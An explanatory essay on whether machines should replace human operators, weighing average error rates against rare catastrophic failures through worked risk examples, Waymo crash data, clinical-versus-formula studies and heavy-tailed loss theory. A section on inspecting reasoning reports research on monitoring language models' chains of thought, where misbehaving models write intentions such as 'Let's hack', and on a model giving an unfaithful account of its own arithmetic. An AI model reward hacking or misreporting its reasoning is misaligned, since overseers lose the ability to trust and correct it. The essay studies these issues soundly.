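# Replacing human operators: average performance, rare catastrophes and the inspection of reasoning

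## What is being compared when a machine is said to beat a human operator?

Software now drives taxis, trades shares, reads medical scans and writes other software, which until recently only people did. The usual argument for handing over such work is that the machine's record shows fewer errors than people make on similar work. In October 2025, for example, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026). A record like this can be accurate and still miss a rare fault that would cause more harm than the machine had prevented.

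An operator is whoever or whatever makes the decisions in a running system, such as a driver, a pilot, a trader, a clinician or an AI agent (a program that acts by itself over many steps). In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) describe generative AI as moving from "chatbot" to "operator", that is, from drafting text to placing orders, routing vehicles and allocating clinical resources. Average performance is an operator's errors or harm per unit of use, such as a mile, flight hour, trade or task, across all observed cases. Exposure is the amount of use, in those units, over which a failure could occur.

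A rare failure may not appear until a system has been used many times. If a failure has probability p on each use, the chance of at least one in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand test queries, but would happen about a thousand times in a day of a billion queries.

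A failure mode is one particular way in which a system goes wrong, with its own trigger and cause. Dai and colleagues mention a Waymo recall, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let the cars pass stopped school buses. Most miles contain no stopped school bus, so the fault would barely affect the crash rate per mile.

The comparison also depends on how safety is measured and which human drivers are included. Engineers say that a self-driving car safer than a human driver has "positive risk balance". They usually mean a lower fatality rate, though *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for counting injuries and perhaps property damage as well. Human drivers also vary widely. Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, attributes 28% of road deaths to driving under the influence and 26% to speeding, and rates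 a 60-year-old driver about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old. Deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between US states. A machine could therefore be safer than the average human driver but less safe than a sober 60-year-old in a new car.

### Two operators

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes. If the probabilities are per year, so is the expected harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook chapter, gives it in euros per year.

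In an invented example, a human operator has 100 small accidents a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, and never has a large one. A machine doing the same job has 10 such small accidents a year, plus a 1% chance each year of one accident that causes 20,000 units of harm.

- Human: 100 × 1 = 100 units a year
- Machine: (10 × 1) + (0.01 × 20,000) = 210 units a year

The machine has a tenth of the accidents and about twice the expected harm.

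Suppose a regulator runs both for ten years and compares the totals. The probability that the machine avoids its large accident throughout is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In those trials, the machine causes 100 units of harm and the human causes 1,000, so the regulator reasonably concludes that the machine is ten times better. In the other 10% or so, the machine causes at least 20,100 units and looks twenty times worse. The machine's expected ten-year total is 2,100 units, but no trial produces a total close to that.

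A trial can be counted correctly and still miss most of the machine's expected harm, because 200 of the 210 units come from a large accident that most trials do not contain. Losses are called heavy-tailed when a few very large ones make up much of the total. A record without a large accident also does little to distinguish a bad machine from a good one. If the yearly chance of the large accident were 0.4% instead of 1%, the machine's expected harm would be 90 units, low enough to justify replacing the human. That better machine would get through ten years without a large accident 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the worse one.

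Changing the numbers changes which operator wins, and on what.

| Operator | Small accidents a year | Large accident (yearly chance × cost) | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | none | 100 |
| Machine | 10 | 1% × 20,000 | 210 |
| Machine with a milder fault | 10 | 1% × 5,000 | 60 |
| Human with a rare large accident | 100 | 2% × 20,000 | 500 |
| Cautious machine | 150 | 0.1% × 20,000 | 170 |

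"The machine is safer" could mean that it has a lower error rate, a lower expected harm or a lower chance of catastrophe. The original machine beats the first human only on error rate. With the milder fault, it also has a lower expected harm, but it still introduces a chance of a large accident where there was none before. The cautious machine has more accidents than the second human, but it does about a third of the expected harm and has a twentieth of the chance of catastrophe.

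The second human matters because the first was a simplification. Real drivers and pilots do have large accidents, and the original machine does better on every measure than an operator who has one every fifty years on average. So a rare catastrophic fault is not an argument against a machine until we know how often human operators have catastrophes.

### The tail

The tail is the rare, most harmful end of the range of possible outcomes, and tail risk is the probability of those outcomes together with the harm they would do. Expected harm includes the tail, as the 200 units show, but combines it with all the other outcomes in a single figure. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought a single figure lost too much information. They called the formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it treats a small chance of great damage as equal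 to a large chance of slight damage.

Kaplan and Garrick's alternative starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least any given level of damage. Expected harm is the mean of this risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the curve itself, or strictly as a family of curves, since the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

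In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They set a severity threshold, such as a runaway response length, and estimate the chance that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution pushes the model past it. Runaway responses are rare under ordinary prompts, so average-case evaluation misses them, but they are costly when they occur. Eshra and colleagues note that the probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, and does not estimate how often the failure would happen in actual use.

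Any such list may be missing the worst item. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability to assign it, given that nothing in it has happened yet. The invented machine's large accident would belong in that category for anyone who knew only its ten-year record.

How much weight the tail should get depends partly on the decision maker's attitude to risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than they get in the average. She also thinks that anyone who chooses to ignore a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly.

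Some proposals apply more than one test. *SAFETY FIRST, ALWAYS*, a framework for self-driving cars from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets, would require at least a tenfold cut in death, injury and crash rates, averaged over all the environments where the cars may drive and weighted by exposure. It would also forbid any increase in those rates within a single environment, so that good results on highways couldn't hide bad ones near schools. Both conditions concern rates, though, and if a regulator judged them from a ten-year record, the invented machine would pass about nine times in ten. Koopman and Widen treat beating human drivers on net risk as one of several criteria for "safe enough". Their other criteria include avoiding negligent driving and conforming to industry safety standards, so they would consider how the car drives and how its makers built it as well as how much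 harm it causes.

### What "reasoning" can mean

People who want to look past the tally usually say that someone should examine the system's reasoning. They may mean any of four things.

Designers make assumptions about the loads, inputs and surroundings that a system will meet. If nobody examines these assumptions, the system can do exactly what its designers intended and still fail because actual conditions differ from those they expected. The people running a system make assumptions too. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, which had several near misses before the 2010 disaster. The crew hoped that, since the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch, in effect inferring safety from a good record.

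Reasoning can also mean the program's logic, the rules in its code. If nobody examines it, nobody knows what the code does on branches that no test has reached. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of adding two five-digit numbers. There are ten billion such sums. The rarest kind, such as 55555 + 44445, needs a carry to run through every digit and, by the paper's figure, makes up 0.002% of the total. An adder that got all of these wrong and every other sum right would be 99.998% accurate, and about 98% of random tests of a thousand sums would miss them all. Someone who knows how carrying works can identify the difficult case without running a test.

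With language models, "reasoning" often refers to the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A monitor is a person or model that reads another system's reasoning or actions and flags problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack". If no monitor reads the chain of thought, such a model can be judged only on what it finally does. They also say that the text is an incomplete record, and that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

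A language model produces each word through internal computation. People write the rules of conventional software, but a language model acquires its own during training, in the form of billions of numerical operations that its developers mostly do not understand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. The researchers found that it added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When they asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it wrongly described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation afterwards, so it is not quite a chain of thought, but a chain of thought may be inaccurate in the same way. Nobody can yet measure directly whether a chain of thought matches the process behind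 it because, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, researchers cannot fully interpret the internal computation they would have to compare it with. Anyone who relies on a model without examining that computation is trusting both its answer and its explanation.

### Testing outcomes and inspecting reasoning

Outcome testing judges a system by its results in trials, simulation or use, without looking at how it reached them. Inspection of reasoning examines how the system reaches its decisions, through its design assumptions, code, written reasoning or internal computation. A success rate shows that the system did the task but not how it did it, a point *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes about benchmarks for language models. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the methods that a right answer can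 hide, including memorization and a chain of errors that cancel out.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, want evaluators to check that a model's written steps are both valid, meaning sound, and faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that actually produced the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was valid but unfaithful, so an inspector who checked only validity would have passed it.

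In practice, people combine the two methods. Someone who reads the adder's logic, notices the long carry and then runs 55555 + 44445 has used inspection to choose an outcome test. The disagreement is about whether, once a machine has a good record, the next hour or dollar should go into collecting more results or into finding out how the machine gets them.

The case for inspection rests on two claims. The two-operator example proves the first, that averages can mislead, but whether they do so in driving or medicine depends on real probabilities and losses. The second claim, that inspecting the reasoning is the better remedy, does not follow from the first. Capping the damage would also work. In the table, reducing the large accident's harm from 20,000 units to 5,000 lowers the machine's expected harm from 210 to 60, and nobody has to understand the fault to do it. Inspection might also find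 nothing. If an inspector had a one in twenty chance of spotting the machine's fault, ten more years of trial would be more likely to reveal it, with a chance of nearly one in ten, but only by letting the accident happen.

Tests can also be improved to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues build deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and use them to estimate how often the original would. This method, called importance sampling, draws extra samples where failures are common and then corrects for the oversampling. Its estimates matched those from brute-force testing, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

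The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to estimate the chance of rare and very harmful behavior from a neural network's internal structure, without having to find an input that sets it off. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the claim that training for average-case performance can leave such behavior uncontrolled. In experiments up to 2024, the center's estimation methods had not outperformed baselines that used importance sampling.

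## Why might a better average be enough?

People who would let average performance decide can accept that a rare fault might do more harm than a machine prevents. They argue that somebody still has to choose between the machine and the people now doing the job, and that counting each side's errors has usually been a better guide than judging how well each side thinks. The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology.

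### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts by judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases weighs them, and nobody adjusts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same task, such as predicting which parolees would reoffend. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts, although many formulas were far from the best possible.

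Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 such studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and came to much the same conclusion. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's work on telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule adds three scores, subtracts two others and compares the total with a cutoff. On 861 patients it was right 70% of the time. The 29 judges who saw the same scores averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

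Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought formulas outperformed experts partly because they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's answer shifts with fatigue and recent cases. They also credited feedback, since a formula's weights are based on past patients' outcomes, which many clinicians never learn.

Experts can still be good at supplying the facts. Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to rate biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, both on individual features and on overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the features did, to a modest degree.

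*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting health and behavior. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the 8 studies that favored the experts, they had information that the formula lacked. A supporter of formulas would count the 65 ties as wins, because a formula costs almost nothing to run.

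Later comparisons in medicine have found smaller gaps between clinicians and models. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared therapists with a machine-learning model at predicting which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right 67% of the time and the therapists 63%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it.

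Most of these studies score accuracy, which treats every error alike. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) separated missed diagnoses, often the more dangerous error, from false alarms. In 36 of 46 comparisons between diagnostic rules and doctors' judgment, the two missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rules missed more in 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, and in those 2 they also raised more false alarms. The formulas' general advantage therefore does not appear for missed diagnoses.

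### The broken leg

Meehl saw an exception to his own rule. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, because the injury matters a great deal and broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one.

In practice, experts see too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones, so they were less accurate than if they had left it alone. The three researchers wanted to keep overrides for cases as plain as the professor's broken leg.

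Average accuracy reflects the harm of needless overrides better than the benefit of justified ones. Needless overrides are common, so a study of a few hundred cases will detect the errors they cause. A justified override may come only once in several thousand cases, and it adds one correct answer to the total whether it fixed a trivial mistake or saved a life. The evidence that experts override badly is therefore solid for ordinary errors but much weaker for the rare case in which the formula is about to make a disastrous one.

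### The cost of waiting

Human drivers go on killing people while a regulator decides whether to replace them. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit policy institute, made this argument to the US Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Kalra, 2017). She counted about 35,000 road deaths in 2015. Alcohol was involved in 29% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%, and computers don't get drunk, distracted or tired. Kalra thought it sensible to allow self-driving cars once they were safer than the average human driver, and saw a case for doing so somewhat earlier if early use would make them improve faster. She also warned that they could bring new dangers, such as cyberattacks.

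Later that year Kalra and her colleague David Groves published a report called *The Enemy of Good*. They described its model separately in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which starts from the premise that a car's safety on its release date matters less than how its safety changes afterwards. The model estimates road deaths year by year from how fast people adopt automated cars, how fast those cars improve, how much people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become.

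Most of the lives would be saved in the later years, when self-driving cars are safer and cover more of the miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Kalra gave the death rate as 1.12 per 100 million miles, which makes about 33,600 deaths a year. If self-driving cars that are 10% safer cover a tenth of those miles, they prevent 1% of the deaths, or about 340 a year. If cars that are 90% safer cover four fifths of the miles, they prevent 72%, or about 24,000 a year.

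RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares three policies, which would allow autonomous vehicles on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It describes two of the 500 futures that the researchers examined.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect, about 90% better |
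| Years until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release also saved more lives in the long term in every other scenario tested, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

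The two futures differ by 520,000 lives. A supporter of early release can therefore concede that the cars may have a terrible hidden fault and still argue that waiting would lead to more deaths, unless the fault's expected toll by 2070 exceeds half a million.

How many deaths waiting causes depends on how the cars improve. In the early-release future, they are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the strict regulator allows the first one onto the road. The strict policy does not lead to safer cars in the end, because in the model, cars are assumed to improve mainly through being driven. In her testimony, Kalra described another way for them to improve. Tesla planned to run its self-driving software in "shadow mode", in which the software works out what it would do while a human drives, and engineers study where the two differ. If the software learned nearly as much this way as from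 real driving, waiting would cause far fewer additional deaths than the model estimates. Kalra noted that nobody had yet validated the method, and that a company without a large fleet of ordinary cars could not use it.

RAND's researchers did not conclude that a 10% improvement would be enough. Kalra said that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than any delay would, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The researchers also knew of no accepted way to tell, before widespread use, whether a car had reached either threshold. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

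### Accuracy without an explanation

Even someone persuaded by these numbers may object to using a machine when nobody understands how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use.

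London went further and argued that explanations in medicine are often wrong. Our knowledge of disease is patchy, and a treatment that makes sense on paper can fail or do harm. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide are a well-known example, though not one from his paper. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and both drugs suppress them, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Someone inspecting the reasoning behind the prescriptions would have approved them, and it took a count of deaths to stop them.

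London thinks that if a system nobody can explain diagnoses more accurately than an understandable one, insisting on the understandable one means accepting more misdiagnosed patients in return for an explanation that may be false. His conditions are that developers verify the system's accuracy on the particular task and kind of patient doctors will use it for, and that doctors not use it for others.

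London's argument works best where results come quickly and in large numbers. A drug trial will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred thousand. Medicine accepts this partly because a doctor can stop prescribing a drug once reports of harm come in, and because most side effects harm one patient at a time.

### Waymo's record

Kalra and Groves had to guess how self-driving cars would perform, but Waymo now has a long record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 actual crashes against 58 expected.

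| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, since most of Waymo's driving has been on ordinary streets. They count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Then they weight the human rate toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

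The researchers also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because a US government estimate puts the share that people do not report to the police at 32%. The correction is national and may not fit these cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably favors the human drivers.

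Other limits are harder to quantify. The mileage data are yearly averages, so the benchmark cannot adjust for time of day, even though human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it partly describes cars that Waymo has since changed. Because the count is only 3, the true long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown when it cannot obtain a police report. If three of those crashes were serious, the 95% reduction would fall to about 90%.

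Evidence from a single city is weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Austin or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both. Human drivers would be expected to have between 3 and 4 over the 21.1 million miles Waymo drove in Austin, and an operator no better than they are would have had none about 3% of the time. In Atlanta, where Waymo drove 8.6 million miles and about 2 crashes were expected, such an operator would have had none about 15% of the time.

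A harder objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, while a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who is probably sober. Waymo says that no public data give both crashes and mileage for such drivers, but Kalra's figures allow a rough check. If alcohol, distraction and tiredness play the same part in serious-injury crashes as in fatal ones, removing every crash that involved any of them would leave about 34 of the 58 expected crashes, still more than ten times Waymo's count. A large gap also remains when the human drivers have newer cars. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

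Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies like Waymo must report even trivial bumps to the government, while human drivers mostly don't, so the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

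That reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports, partly because it covers much milder crashes. The reduction also varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, which a careful car has less control over. Waymo's figures show a similar pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues say their result applies only to the driverless vehicles they studied, and that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

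There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have lower rates of both everyday and serious crashes than human drivers on these streets. But Waymo says that the crash statistics do not determine whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before each software release through a safety case, a structured argument that lists possible hazards and the evidence that the company has dealt with them. It then uses the statistics to check the process. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough to make one.

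### Human catastrophes and human supervisors

People cause disasters too, including well-trained people with good records. On March 27, 1977, at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a KLM captain who was one of the airline's senior instructors began his takeoff without clearance, in fog, while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in, because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to keep hijackers out. The aircraft flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

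Someone who favors the average would count such cases against human operators, but they are rare. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count of eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights, or about one in every 125 million. Software that replaced pilots would eliminate these crashes, but it would improve safety only if the new kinds of crash it introduced were even rarer.

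A common compromise is to let the machine do the work and have a person watch for the rare fault. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this tends to disappoint. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the hardest moments to the operator. Between those moments the operator has to watch a process in which almost nothing goes wrong, and experiments on vigilance had found that people cannot keep that up for much more than half an hour. Operators' skills also fade for lack of practice, so they become less prepared to handle a failure as the automation improves.

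Recent studies of doctors support her argument. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' skills faded at four Polish centers that had introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

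In the two-operator example, a supervisor who prevented a share c of the machine's large accidents would reduce its yearly harm to 10 + 200 × (1 − c) units. This is below the human's 100 only if c is more than 55%. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions less often than that, even though they were looking at every scan and wrong suggestions came far more often than once in a hundred years. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it would be unwise to assume that a human supervisor can prevent enough of a machine's rare, large accidents.

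### What a human operator can add

The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error took place on September 26, 1983. A Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radar had picked up nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

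Petrov had spotted a broken leg, because he knew things about how wars start and how new equipment behaves that were not among the system's inputs and would not have appeared in any tally of its past alarms. The stakes were also so lopsided that one correct override could outweigh a very large number of needless ones, and studies of average accuracy are worst at judging such situations. But his case doesn't show how often people in his position get it right, since it is famous because he did. He later said he hadn't been sure, while Dawes, Faust and Meehl's clinicians were often confident in their overrides.

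A broader defense of human operators is that they rarely fail badly. *Humans are very reliable agents* starts from the US rate of about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. The post compares this with the best reliability that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reached with its text-generating models, which was about 99.997%, or one failure in 33,000. It attributes the slow arrival of self-driving cars to researchers measuring average-case performance, when driving requires a machine to match humans' worst-case performance.

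The arithmetic is weaker than it looks. One commenter objects that few of those 100 decisions are matters of life and death, since a driver who makes a poor one can usually correct it with the next. Other commenters credit the engineers who spent a century designing roads, cars and surgical procedures around human mistakes. This weakens the argument that people are inherently reliable, but it is also a reason for caution about machines, which may make kinds of mistakes that nobody designed the roads to handle.

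The post said that self-driving cars weren't in use on a large scale, which Waymo's record shows is now out of date. The post's standard, deaths per mile, has held up better. It is also an average, but of the outcome people most want to avoid, and a supporter of average performance could adopt it as the test. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. The post also described how such engineering could go wrong, by producing systems that are almost always safe but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

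*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of a language model's errors as well as their number, to test the kind of claim that OpenAI makes from GDPval, its benchmark of office work. ChatGPT 5.2 matched or beat human professionals in 74.9% of GDPval tasks, but that score doesn't show how bad its work was on the rest.

Perrett and colleagues took their test from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each entrant wrote a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, working from written instructions without seeing the data. The organizers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians entered, and the organizers later added nine entries that combined the best methods. Perrett's team gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty separate times and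 ran the resulting programs.

Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight used an existing software package for a method called causal forests and did about as well as the middling human entries, though they understated the uncertainty in their estimates. Five failed catastrophically, with typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues used this unit because it adjusts for how much the outcome varies, and statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The typical errors of the human entries had a standard deviation of just 0.029 on the same scale.

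The failures had subtle causes, such as weighting the data wrongly, ignoring part of the instructions, or giving extra weight to the observations with the most error. They happened when the model wrote a statistical method from scratch instead of calling a package that people had already written and checked. Every attempt began from identical instructions, so a tester who saw just one program, and happened to get one of the eight good ones, would have had no warning that others were faulty.

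The human experts in the study did better than the programs on average as well as in the tail, so the study does not provide an example of a machine with a better average and a worse tail. Anyone choosing by average error would have chosen the people. But the choice of average matters a lot. Twelve of the 20 programs gave coherent answers, so a benchmark that scored each one as a pass or a fail could have shown a 60% success rate. The mean error of the 17 programs that ran was about 19 billion standard deviations, and two of them accounted for nearly all of it.

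The test also covered only one model, since superseded, on one task. And a larger error does not always do more harm. Any analyst would throw out an estimate wrong by billions of standard deviations. The program with a typical error of 3 is more worrying, because its answers were badly wrong but might have looked plausible enough to act on. Perrett and colleagues doubt that human checking reliably catches such mistakes. They point to a 13-hour Amazon Web Services outage, which they trace to AI-written code, and to a leading law firm that filed court papers citing cases that did not exist.

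## When do rare failures outweigh a better average?

In the two-operator example, small accidents cause 90 fewer units of harm a year with the machine than with the human. The machine's large accident cancels that benefit once its yearly probability times its harm reaches 90 units, as with a 1% chance of 9,000 units, a 0.1% chance of 90,000 or a 0.01% chance of 900,000. Whether rare failures outweigh a better average therefore depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get bigger. The biggest losses hardly matter if a loss ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, but they matter as much as the small ones if it is only ten times rarer.

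### Heavy tails

The Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, expresses this as a formula. If x is the smallest loss worth counting, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount y is

P(loss > y) = (x/y)^α

The exponent α determines how heavy the tail is. Multiplying the loss by ten divides its probability by 10^α, which is 1,000 when α is 3 but only about 13 when α is 1.1. The mean loss is αx/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When the mean is infinite, each loss is still finite, but the running average never settles because a loss large enough to raise it again eventually occurs.

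If the mean is finite, the worst fraction p of losses accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. Let t be the loss that only a fraction p of losses exceed, so that (x/t)^α = p and t = x·p^(−1/α). Losses above t follow the same curve with t in place of x, so their mean is αt/(α − 1). Multiplying that by p and dividing by the overall mean gives p·t/x = p^(1 − 1/α).

| Exponent α | Mean loss, if the smallest is 1 | Share of harm from the worst 1% of losses | Losses smaller than the mean |
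|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 81% |
| 1.16 | 7.25 | 53% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 93% |
| 0.55 | infinite | not defined | all |

If the harm from accidents follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.16, the worst fifth of accidents cause four fifths of the harm, which is the 80/20 rule. With an exponent of 1.1, an operator could eliminate the mildest 99% of accidents and still cause two thirds of the original harm.

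A heavy tail also makes the average in a record unreliable, and usually too low, because the record leaves out large losses that have not happened yet. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, treats relying on such an average as a central error in the study of risk. With a tail exponent α of 1.1, the largest 0.1% of losses account for 53% of all harm. About 37% of records with a thousand losses contain none that large, and those records show, on average, less than half of the true mean. Other records contain a huge loss and overshoot the mean. These errors balance out over many records, but an analyst normally has only one.

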